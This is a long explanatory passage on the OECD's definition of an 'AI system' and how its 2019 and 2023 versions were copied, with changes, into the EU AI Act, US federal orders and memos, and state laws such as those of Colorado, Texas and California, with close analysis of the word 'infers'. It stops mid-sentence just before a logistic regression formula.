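# The OECD definition of an AI system and what laws built on it cover

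## What the OECD definition says and what a definition does in a law

Many laws now define an "AI system" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. The wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries. Its council adopted the first version on 22 May 2019 as part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and replaced it on 8 November 2023. The European Union's AI Act and several US state laws use the newer wording with small changes, so a definition that governments negotiated for a policy statement now helps determine which software is subject to legal duties.

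The OECD definition is not legally binding. It appears in a Recommendation, which is a political commitment that participating governments need only do their best to follow, unlike an OECD Decision, which binds members. The OECD also limits the definition to the purposes of the Recommendation. A shop owner whose software meets the definition has no legal duties as a result unless a legislature copies the wording into a statute and attaches duties to it.

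The OECD chose early on to define "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is a more tangible subject for policy. *What is AI?*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a continuum of features with no sharp boundary for what counts as AI. Its example is optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text. This software uses textbook AI methods, but the general public no longer thinks of it as AI.

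### The 2019 and 2023 texts

A group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society prepared the 2019 Recommendation over four meetings. The table compares the Recommendation's definition with its 2023 replacement clause by clause.

| Part | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system that can" | "a machine-based system that" |
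| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
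| Degrees | "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The phrase "human-defined objectives" fitted large language models badly, since nobody writes out a chatbot's objectives in code. In its account of the revision, the OECD gives the example of a self-driving system that may obey traffic rules without any representation of their purpose, which is to protect lives. The OECD also cites ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human-written text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method guided by people's judgements of the model's answers.

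The OECD's explanatory memorandum, OECD (2024), followed in March 2024. It distinguishes four kinds of objective, which can overlap in one system. A developer can code the objective directly, as in a game-playing program. The objective can be implicit in rules, such as a rule to stop at a red light. It can come from training data. Or the system can learn it in use, as a recommender does when it narrows down what a user likes. Because implicit objectives count, software made of human-written rules can meet the definition, which is important for older government and banking software.

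Specialists disagree about whether this edit was an improvement. *Lineage Entries* (Custis, Walker and colleagues), a set of signed commentaries from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, includes both views. Christine Custis, a computer scientist, thinks the old phrase was already failing to describe how AI is developed, because developers now use AI models to help train other AI models and people supply only general principles. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that a regulator cannot tell what an implicit objective is, and that the edit removed the human developer from the definition. The memorandum partly answers Mitchell's objection by tracing every system's objectives back to a human who started its development. But legislatures copy the definition without the memorandum, so their laws lack that explanation.

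The largest change was the addition of "infers". The OECD says the word emphasizes the role of input, which people or machines may provide. Its account of the revision illustrates the verb with an image classifier, a network that takes in pixels, performs additions and multiplications, and outputs a label. This is inference in the engineering sense of running a finished model on new input. On this reading the word excludes very little, because a spreadsheet also takes input and computes an output from it.

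The memorandum gives the phrase a wider meaning. According to the OECD, "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to the period when developers build the system and derive a model from data or other inputs. On this reading, the words "how to" mean that a system can infer a method as well as an answer. The EU has since made this capacity the main dividing line in its own law, so the difference between the two OECD explanations matters.

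Mitchell makes two further, opposing complaints about "infers". One is that the word leaves out systems that everyone calls AI, such as the 1960s rule-based chatbot ELIZA and the chess computer Deep Blue, neither of which learned from data in the modern way. The OECD disagrees about Deep Blue. Deep Blue's engineers supplied the rules of chess, but the OECD attributes the good moves to the program's own reasoning about future positions, and it counts such knowledge-based programs as AI systems.

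Mitchell's other complaint is harder to answer. A traditional weather forecast takes sensor readings, runs them through physics equations and produces a prediction that farmers act on. Few people would call that AI, but nothing in the OECD definition clearly excludes it. The OECD seems content with this. It describes the definition as inclusive, covering both simple and complex systems, and points out that a simple system can still carry risk.

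The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs in 2023 to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI. The word did not technically widen the definition, because the OECD regards text, images and video as a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, but it removed a possible argument that generative systems were excluded. The US Congress had based a 2020 federal definition on the older OECD text. Nathan Walker, a Rutgers University specialist in AI ethics and law who also contributed to *Lineage Entries*, warns that without the word "generate", the federal definition could be read as excluding generative systems. The 2023 OECD version also put "such as" before the outputs, which turned a closed list into a set of examples. The OECD's published reasons do not mention that change.

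"Real" became "physical" because the old contrast implied that virtual environments are unreal, when software does take real actions in them.

The OECD added "adaptiveness" to the last sentence, meaning a system's ability to keep learning and changing after people start using it. The standard example is voice recognition that adjusts to its user. The OECD also dropped "designed to operate with varying levels", since a reader might have thought that one system's autonomy had to vary over time. The new sentence describes AI systems in general and doesn't exclude any, so a system with no adaptiveness still qualifies. The memorandum explains that adaptiveness still matters to regulators because a safety check at launch may stop being valid once the system has changed, and because it is much harder to vouch for every future version under every possible stream of data than for a fixed system.

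There was also a diplomatic reason for the timing. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, and the OECD said it wanted its definition to line up with work in the EU and Japan.

### Building and using, models and systems

The memorandum divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase. In the building phase of a spam filter, for example, developers train it on e-mails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, which adjusts the filter's internal numbers until they capture the pattern. In the use phase, the numbers usually stay fixed while the filter sorts new mail. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) adopt the OECD's two-phase view and conclude that a feature in the definition may be present in one phase and absent from the other. So a filter that learns nothing after release is still an AI system.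 The phases can overlap, because a business that buys a system may continue to train it.

The building phase produces an AI model. The memorandum treats the model as a core component of the system, the part that turns inputs into outputs. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system built around the model GPT-3.5. Many systems can use the same model.

The distinction between an AI model and an AI system is less firm than it looks. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from official documents and academic papers and found 83 for "AI system" and related terms and 43 for "AI model". They trace most of the official definitions to the OECD, whose own meaning of "model" has changed. In 2019 a model was a representation of the system's surroundings, something like a map. A 2022 OECD framework kept that description, but its diagram put the model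 where the system's decision logic had been. By 2024 the term also covered any function that maps inputs to outputs. The OECD notes that people interpret the word differently. This does little harm in a non-binding text, but in a statute that gives different duties to the makers of models and the makers of systems, the interpretation can decide who is liable.

Sun and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the model from the system in AI based on neural networks. They define the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as one or more models plus an interface and whatever connects the parts. The standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot are therefore part of the system, as is a database that the chatbot searches before it answers. A company that rewrites those instructions changes the system but not the model.

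The OECD's older scheme, set out in a 2019 expert report, described an AI system as having sensors, decision logic and actuators, which are the parts that act on the world. Read strictly, it oddly excluded a program that only calculates a credit score, because such a program has no actuators. The report's diagram allowed a human to be the actuator, so the system became the program plus the bank clerk who approves or refuses the loan.

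### Scope as a series of gates

Drafters distinguish a law's definitions from its scope. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who write EU legislation, describes scope as the situations and persons to which an act applies. Definitions set out what the act's words mean and should not contain duties, because readers would overlook them there. In the manual's example of scope, an act that applies to all vehicles with a top speed of 25 km/h or more may contain some rules only for those that reach 50 km/h. It must not contain a rule for a 20 km/h vehicle, because its maker could reasonably stop reading at the scope article.

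Most AI laws define "AI system" broadly, then narrow what they cover with further conditions. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguishes four questions that a scope clause settles: what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when it starts to apply.

The EU's AI Act limits its coverage through its definition of an AI system, the people and places it applies to, and its exemptions. Software must first meet the definition. Under Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, wherever the provider is based. Companies that use an AI system in their work also have duties. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a bank that uses someone else's CV-screening tool. The same page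 lists exemptions for research before release and for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The next test is how the system is used, and it excludes the most systems. The Act bans a few practices, heavily regulates a list of high-risk uses, and requires some other systems to be transparent. According to the European Commission, the "vast majority" of AI systems fall into none of these groups and carry no requirements under the Act. The last test is whether the duties apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so a system that meets every other test may have nothing to comply with yet.

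The Act has a separate definition and chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different systems.

Colorado's 2024 act, as passed, similarly adopted the OECD wording almost whole and then limited its main duties to systems used in consequential decisions, those about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. According to Custis and colleagues, businesses with fewer than 50 employees had lighter duties if they did not feed their own data into the system.

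A broad definition of AI does little damage in a law where meeting the definition imposes no duties by itself. This answers much of a common objection. Schuett argues that legislators should not use the term AI to set a law's scope at all. He considers the definitions he reviewed, including the OECD's 2019 text, too vague and far too broad, since they cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. He would name the sources of risk directly: a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physical interaction with the environment. But in a layered law, a game-playing program can meet the definition without meeting the further conditions that trigger duties. The EU's list of high-risk uses also already comes close to regulating by application, as Schuett recommends.

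A definition that is too narrow is a worse problem than one that is too broad, because software that falls outside it escapes the high-risk rules however much harm it does. Lawyers at Linklaters, in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, doubt that this will happen often. They call the Act "inch wide; mile deep" and expect that the technology behind most of the heavily regulated uses will clearly be AI. That is probably right for facial recognition, but less certain for lending or welfare payments, where simple scoring formulas and written rules can decide the outcome.

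### Eight test systems

Eight examples, some ordinary and some not, serve to try out the definition and its rivals:

- **Sales spreadsheet:** averages a shop's past sales to forecast next month's.
- **Benefits engine:** applies eligibility rules that officials wrote, and grants or refuses a payment.
- **Hand-built credit scorecard:** adds up points for facts such as income and missed payments, with every point value chosen by an analyst.
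- **Partly automated credit scorecard:** looks the same to the borrower, but a statistical program set some of the point values from records of past loans.
- **Hiring ranker:** learned from past applications and puts new candidates in order for a recruiter.
- **Public chatbot:** a large language model behind an interface that anyone can use.
- **Small biology model:** trained cheaply on biological data, with abilities that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen.
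- **Internal frontier model:** among the most capable in existence, but used only by the staff of the company that made it.

The last four clearly meet the OECD definition. The benefits engine probably does too, if we follow the memorandum's treatment of rules and unstated objectives. Whether the spreadsheet and the hand-built scorecard meet it depends on how broadly "infers" is read.

Only some of the systems that meet the definition are subject to a legal duty. The hiring ranker clearly falls within the EU's high-risk uses and Colorado's consequential decisions. The internal frontier model may be the most powerful of the eight, but its developer has put nothing on the market, and the EU exempts research before release. The OECD definition does not distinguish the small biology model from a program that recommends music.

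## How the wording spread into general AI laws

Lawmakers copied the OECD definition in two waves, one for each version. The 2019 text went into a US federal statute and from there into several presidential orders. The 2023 text went into the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty and state laws in Colorado, Texas and California. Most drafters changed a few words, and some of those changes affect which software a law covers.

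Sun and colleagues trace the basic idea behind the OECD definition to *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that predates the OECD's work on AI. The book describes AI in terms of agents that perceive their surroundings and act on them. The OECD's expert group named it as its conceptual basis, which helps explain why the definition refers to inputs, outputs and environments but not to harm.

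### The 2019 text in US federal law

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a larger defence act. It organises federal research through an initiative office, an advisory committee and research institutes. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) reproduces the Act's definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15.

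The first sentence of the AI definition in the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 repeats the OECD's 2019 text nearly word for word. Congress left out the OECD's remark on autonomy and added a sentence on how AI systems work. According to that sentence, the systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and then use "model inference" to formulate options for information or action. "Inference" here has its engineering meaning of running a model to produce an output.

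Congress also took most of this added sentence from the OECD, in this case from its expert group's 2019 report. But the experts wrote that a system could abstract its perceptions into models "manually or automatically", and Congress kept only the automated route. A lender could therefore argue that the hand-built credit scorecard falls outside the federal definition, because an analyst chose every point value, while the partly automated one falls inside it. The argument works only if the added sentence sets conditions, but the sentence may just describe what AI systems typically do.

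The definition then spread by cross-reference. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI, defined AI by citing section 9401(3). It also defined "AI system", a term the 2020 act leaves undefined, as any software, hardware or tool that "operates in whole or in part using AI". Under that wording, an entire payroll program is an AI system if it includes one machine-learned fraud check.

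President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office. But his own order of 23 January 2025, on removing barriers to AI, used the same definition, from section 9401(3), according to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Nathan Walker, in the commentaries by Custis and colleagues, counts six executive orders with this definition that the two presidents issued between 2023 and 2025.

These orders use the 2020 wording, including "human-defined objectives" and a closed list of outputs that omits content. Walker wants Congress to rewrite the section. His draft would cover "direct or indirect" human-defined objectives, add the generation of new content, and mention autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment.

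A more recent White House order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not define AI. Its key term is "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after classified tests of their cyber abilities.

### The Pentagon's rival definition

Congress had already written a different definition in 2018, in section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act. In the Aspen Digital handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) call it the first legal definition of AI in Congress, although bills had mentioned AI since the 1970s.

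The McCain definition has five alternatives, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities
- a system that somebody designed to think or act like a human
- a set of techniques, such as machine learning, that approximates a cognitive task
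- a system that somebody designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot

Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on it, thinks the Defense Department chose a broad definition over a precise one. The department needed a common vocabulary for planning and buying, a basis for a senior official in charge of AI, and a justification for large research budgets at a time of worry about China. A loose definition does little harm for those purposes, because nobody is fined if the department counts too many projects as AI.

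The wording would work badly in a law with penalties, because whether a system was designed "to think or act like a human" depends on what its designers intended. Which abilities count as "human-like" also changes over time. Arithmetic, for example, once required trained clerks. Walker prefers the 2020 text partly because Congress removed these comparisons with people.

Even so, the McCain definition governs how federal agencies manage their own AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted it in memo M-25-21 in April 2025. Because the five alternatives are so loose, OMB added notes on how to read them. Agencies must leave out robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed office routines) and any other system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". But they may not treat a system as too simple to count because it has few parameters or little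 training data. Systems count whether they are fully autonomous, partly autonomous or not autonomous.

Because the memo excludes human-written rules, it wouldn't cover the benefits engine, one of the eight test systems, if a federal agency used it. If the agency replaced the engine with a model trained on past decisions, even a very small one, the memo would apply. The use would also count as "high-impact", because the model's output would be the main basis for granting or refusing a payment. The agency would have to test the model before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and offer people a human review and a chance to appeal. If it couldn't meet these requirements, it would have to stop using the model unless it obtained a waiver. The memo gives no appeal rights to people whom the rule-based engine refuses, though they may have such rights under other laws.

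M-25-21 also defines "AI system" more narrowly than Biden's order did. It takes the term from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, in which Congress excluded common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor or a map navigation system.

Walker says that OMB and the 2022 act "incorrectly" refer to an outdated definition. "Outdated" is fair, but "incorrectly" seems too strong because Congress never repealed section 238(g) and wrote the 2020 definition only for the chapter on the national AI initiative, so both remain valid law for their own purposes. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), which tells agencies how to list their AI uses, still relies on M-25-21. Drafters of new federal bills borrow from both definitions, sometimes in the same bill, according to Cavello and colleagues. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating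 Artificial Intelligence* tells members of Congress that there is no single, widely agreed definition.

### How the EU arrived at the OECD wording

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, defined AI by technique. An AI system was software developed with at least one method listed in an annex, and that could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives. The annex had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems; and a group for statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the annex without a new law.

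A list of techniques is easy to check, but this one covered a lot of ordinary software, and critics objected to that. The shop's sales spreadsheet, for example, arguably qualified because it uses a statistical method, averaging, to produce a prediction. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, a 2024 history by Trincado Castán describes a dispute between people who wanted a broad definition covering all AI techniques and some other software, and people who wanted one covering only specific techniques.

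In December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a narrower text that removed the statistical group. *International definitions of AI*, a compilation by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the new wording. It defined an AI system as one that operates with "elements of autonomy" and "infers how to achieve" its objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council said it wanted clear criteria for telling AI apart from simpler software.

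In June 2023, the European Parliament instead removed any mention of techniques from the definition. Its text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with ..." and can generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives".

The OECD adopted its revised definition on 8 November 2023, and the EU's negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act a month later. The Act's final definition, in Article 3(1), closely follows the OECD's new text, as the OECD had hoped.

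The EU only partly copied the OECD's wording. The Council's draft used "infers" eleven months before the OECD adopted it, and the Parliament's draft used "explicit or implicit objectives" five months before the OECD did. Sun and colleagues say the influence ran in both directions.

This history may affect how judges read the AI Act. The Council added "infers" to the draft as part of an effort to exclude simpler software. The OECD uses the same verb but accepts that its definition covers simple systems. A lawyer who wants a narrow reading of the EU's definition can therefore cite the Council's purpose. The EU also dropped the annex that listed AI techniques, so companies can no longer check a product against that list and now depend on the Commission's guidelines.

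### The operative words side by side

All the texts below except South Korea's describe a "machine-based system" (California has "engineered or machine-based"). They differ in the other parts of the definition.

| Text | Objectives | Central verb | Outputs | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "make" | closed list of three | separate sentence |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | "human-defined objectives" | "make" | same closed list | not mentioned |
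| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infers ... how to generate" | "such as", four examples | separate sentence |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2023 | in the defining sentence |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2023 | same as OECD 2023 | separate sentence |
| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 | "any explicit or implicit objective" | "infers ... how to generate" | "including", four examples | not mentioned |
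| Texas HB 149, 2025 | same as Colorado | same as Colorado | same as Colorado | not mentioned |
| California AB 2885, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infer ... how to generate" | no examples | in the defining sentence |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | given objectives | infers | three examples | in the defining sentence |

The most important difference among the newer texts is how they treat autonomy. The OECD definition ends with the remark that systems vary in autonomy. This excludes nothing, so a program with no autonomy can still qualify. The EU's drafters moved autonomy into the defining sentence, so that an AI system is one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble describes this as "some degree of independence" from human involvement. Under this wording, a tool that does nothing unless a person carries out each step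 is not an AI system in the EU. M-25-21, by contrast, expressly includes systems that are not autonomous. The difference affects few products, because most software that computes a result does so without help once somebody has started it.

The EU treated adaptiveness differently. A system "may exhibit" it after deployment, so a system that never changes still qualifies.

The EU definition uses the phrase "varying levels", which the OECD dropped in 2023 because it could be misread. California's legislature then described AI as a "system that varies in its level of autonomy", which can be misread in the same way. Taken literally, this would exclude a chatbot whose autonomy stays the same from one day to the next. Courts are unlikely to accept a reading that excludes most AI, but the drafters could have avoided the problem by copying the OECD's wording more exactly.

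California took the opening words of its definition, "engineered or machine-based", from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. The framework combined the OECD's 2019 text with the phrase "engineered system" from ISO/IEC 22989, an international technical standard.

The Texas definition uses Colorado's wording, down to "infers from the inputs the system receives", although the law firm DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes it as mirroring the EU's. Like Colorado's, it has no autonomy condition, and on its face it is a little wider than the EU's.

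Colorado's act also excludes calculators, spell-checkers, anti-virus software and video games from its high-risk category, unless such a tool takes part in a consequential decision. The drafters would have had little reason to exclude calculators if everyone had been sure that a calculator does not "infer" and so falls outside the definition.

South Korea's act only partly fits the pattern. Its definition of an AI system uses "infers" and mentions adaptiveness, as the OECD's 2023 text does, but keeps the older references to given objectives and to real and virtual environments. It also requires the system to be based on "artificial intelligence", which the act defines separately as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and perception. That comparison with people is closer to the McCain definition than to the OECD's. A Korean company could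 therefore argue that its software is not an AI system because it imitates no human ability, even if it infers outputs.

### Where each law stands

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), has been in force since August 2024. The amending regulation of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), appears to have left it unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new banned practices, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) also mentions scope clarifications and calls the amendments targeted. The omnibus should not require a company that worked out in 2025 whether its software is an AI system to do so again, but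 it may have changed the date on which the company's duties start.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more member states, opened its convention for signature in September 2024. The convention binds only states that ratify it. South Korea's act took effect in January 2026.

In the United States, the 2020 federal definition remains in effect. California's definition, in AB 2885, took effect on 1 January 2025. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists no requirements or penalties under AB 2885 because the bill only supplies a uniform definition for other California laws. Texas's act took effect on 1 January 2026. Colorado has since repealed its 2024 act, which was the source of Texas's wording.

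Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, criticises Colorado's act by name and directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, but it also asks the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones. If Congress passed such a law, its definition of AI would help decide which state rules survive, and a broader definition would override more state protections.

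The Texas act already cancels city and county ordinances that regulate AI, so a broader meaning of "artificial intelligence system" leaves cities and counties less room to make their own rules.

### Why drafters copy

The OECD argues that if governments all use the same definition of an AI system, their rules can work together across borders. A company that sells applicant-ranking software in Dublin and Dallas can then determine once whether the product is an AI system, though it must still check its duties under each law. The EU's legislators gave similar reasons in the AI Act's preamble, citing legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance.

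BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Oracle and OpenAI, also recommended the OECD definition in 2023, in comments on a South Korean bill that preceded the AI Basic Act. Walker reports widespread industry support, but Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, writing in the same collection, knows of no practitioners who use the definition and doubts that industry accepts it. Walker and Mitchell are probably describing different people. A company's lawyers and lobbyists want one definition for every market, and they can accept a broad one if the duties depend on something else. Engineers don't need a legal definition to do their work, and this one uses their terms in ways they find wrong.

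Reusing a definition also saves effort and reduces political risk. Cavello and colleagues interviewed legislative staff and repeatedly found the same definitions in laws with very different goals. Drafters reused them whole, changed them lightly or combined them, often knowing little about the assumptions behind the original. The easiest method is to cite a definition by section number, as the executive orders do, and the McCain definition is the one drafters most often adopt this way without change. Reusing a definition that both parties have already voted for also leaves less to negotiate.

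Copying the definition into US federal law has become riskier, because the exact words now matter more. Until 2024, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. Nicholas Garcia, who wrote the handbook's introduction, argues that Congress can no longer rely on agencies to fix a vague definition.

The other risk is that a law copies a definition without the terms that limited its effect. Colorado's act used "artificial intelligence system" together with "high-risk" and "consequential decision", which excluded most software from the main duties. Texas copied the definition word for word but left out the high-risk category, so its bans on discrimination and on manipulating people apply to any AI system, however simple. Texas limits these bans by the developer's or deployer's intent instead. Discrimination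 counts only if it is intentional, and a worse outcome for a protected group is not enough to prove intent. A hiring ranker that unintentionally put older applicants lower could have made its owner liable under Colorado's act, but it breaks no rule in Texas's AI act.

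## What "infers" means and which software the EU leaves out

Under the EU's AI Act, software is an AI system only if it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act does not define "infers". Statisticians, engineers and lawyers use the word differently, so a company that relies on the wrong sense can misjudge whether the Act applies to its product.

### Four senses of the word

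In everyday English, to infer is to draw a conclusion from facts or assumptions. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, a 2026 paper by Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, compares this sense with two technical ones. In statistics, inference means drawing conclusions about a population from a sample of it. In machine learning, it means applying a trained model to a new case. A researcher who estimates from patient records how much morning stiffness raises the odds of arthritis is doing statistical inference. A website that later applies this estimate to one visitor's answers is doing inference in the machine learning sense.

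The legal sense of "infers" covers both activities. Under recital 12 in the Act's preamble, the capability to infer includes "the process of obtaining the outputs" and also a capability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". A recital has no binding force of its own, but it guides courts in reading the articles.

In its guidelines on the definition, the European Commission links obtaining outputs mainly to the use phase of a system's life and deriving models mainly to the building phase. It interprets the Act's phrase "infers, how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase. This narrows the definition a great deal, because nearly all software would qualify if only the use phase counted. When the building phase counts, the test is whether a person specified the method or the system worked it out.

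Recital 12 lists two kinds of technique that enable inference. Machine learning approaches learn from data how to achieve an objective, while logic- and knowledge-based approaches draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded or from a symbolic description of the task. Under the recital, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling".

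Data Protection Report, a blog by lawyers, argues that this recital contradicts itself. People also write the rules of logic-based systems, so the recital seems to both include and exclude the same software.

The Commission says its reading is consistent with the technical standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions. But under the standard, a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. Almost any calculation therefore counts as inference, so the standard doesn't help decide which software to leave out.

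### Why the other elements exclude so little

The Commission divides the definition into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, may be adaptive, has objectives, infers, produces outputs and can influence an environment. In his 2024 comments on the Act, which Poretschkin cites, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker argued that only inference distinguishes AI systems from conventional software.

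*The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, a paper by Villalobos-Quesada from Leiden University Medical Centre, examines the elements one by one and reaches a similar result. Tax software that only applies rules written by people illustrates this. It runs on a machine and has an explicit objective, though an implicit one would also do. It produces a figure, and the Act's list of outputs only gives examples. The figure can influence what somebody pays, and the Act requires only the potential to influence. The software doesn't learn after release, but the Commission confirms that adaptiveness is optional.

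The Commission calls autonomy a necessary condition, but a program meets it if a person types in the data and the software produces the result by itself. Linklaters lawyers, writing in Conventus Law, object that even Word runs without any intervention from Microsoft.

Poretschkin explains how the term "autonomy" was weakened. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, an agent is autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own perceptions and learning instead of its designer's prior knowledge. The AI Act uses the term to mean something closer to automation, which ordinary software has too. One clause in the guidelines is closer to the textbook's meaning, since it describes an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". If that clause excludes programs that only follow human-written rules, the autonomy test is almost the same as the inference test; otherwise, it excludes hardly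 anything. Either way, the definition depends on inference to separate AI systems from other software.

### What companies and others asked for

Before the Commission explained the definition, its AI Office opened a four-week public consultation on 13 November 2024 (Bertuzzi, 2024). The country shares in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote for the AI Office, imply about 383 replies. Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how important it was to clarify each element of the definition.

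| Element | Replies rating it 1 (least important) | Replies rating it 10 (most important) |
|---|---|---|
| "infers ... how to generate outputs" | 32 | 142 |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness" | 48 | 111 |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | 69 | 46 |
| the list of outputs | 80 | 43 |
| "machine-based system" | 125 | 37 |

Autonomy also worried people. More than 61% of those who rated it, 205 replies, gave it 8 or higher.

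Industry bodies and companies that provide or use AI sent 47.2% of the replies, and citizens sent 5.74%. This skew probably matters little for the ratings, since an unclear word is a problem for everyone, but it matters more for views on what the Act should leave out. Many respondents wanted to exclude rule-based tools, spreadsheet macros, and linear and logistic regression, which are standard statistical methods for predicting a number or a probability. A common argument was that these models do not learn after deployment, but this argument fails because the Act's wording makes such learning optional.

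Some respondents had the opposite worry, that developers would relabel AI systems as traditional software to escape the rules. CEPS recommended a complexity threshold, a list of examples that are not AI, and more attention to a system's possible effects on society. The Commission's guidelines contain many examples, but no complexity threshold and no test based on effects.

### The four groups the Commission leaves out

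The Commission published the guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final version, C(2025) 5053, on 29 July 2025. The guidelines describe four kinds of software that may fall outside the definition even though some of it can infer "in a narrow manner".

| Group | The Commission's reason | Its examples |
|---|---|---|
| Improving mathematical optimisation | It speeds up or approximates established methods and does not go beyond basic data processing | Machine learning that estimates cloud processes inside a physics-based weather simulation; a model that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate bandwidth |
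| Basic data processing | It follows fixed instructions and never learns, reasons or models | Database filters; ordinary spreadsheets; a dashboard that charts sales by region |
| Classical heuristics | It applies predefined rules of thumb and does not learn from data | A chess program that uses the minimax algorithm |
| Simple prediction | A basic statistical rule can match its performance | Last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow; the average past price as the forecast for a share |

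None of these examples makes a decision about a person. Most are harmless to leave out, and few people would want to regulate a database filter. The difficulties arise because the general reasons for leaving them out apply to much more than these examples.

The weather example partly addresses the complaint by Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face that the OECD definition covers traditional forecasting. In the EU, a physics-based forecast can fall outside the definition even if machine learning speeds up part of the calculation. A forecast that replaced the physics with a neural network would probably be covered.

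The Commission's explanation for the weather and satellite examples is weak, though. The Commission says that such systems adjust themselves to compute more efficiently rather than adjusting their decision-making models "in an intelligent way", which explains artificial intelligence in terms of intelligence. The Linklaters lawyers add that many AI tools simply solve optimisation problems, and that the weather exclusion seems to depend on a system's purpose rather than its technology.

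### Whether regression infers

In paragraph 42, the most disputed passage, the Commission excludes systems that improve optimisation or that accelerate and approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It reasons that "those models have the capacity to infer" but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'".

Villalobos-Quesada tests the definition on a real case, a tool called SPIDeRR that estimates a person's chance of having a rheumatic disease from an online questionnaire. It uses logistic regression, which computes a probability p as follows:

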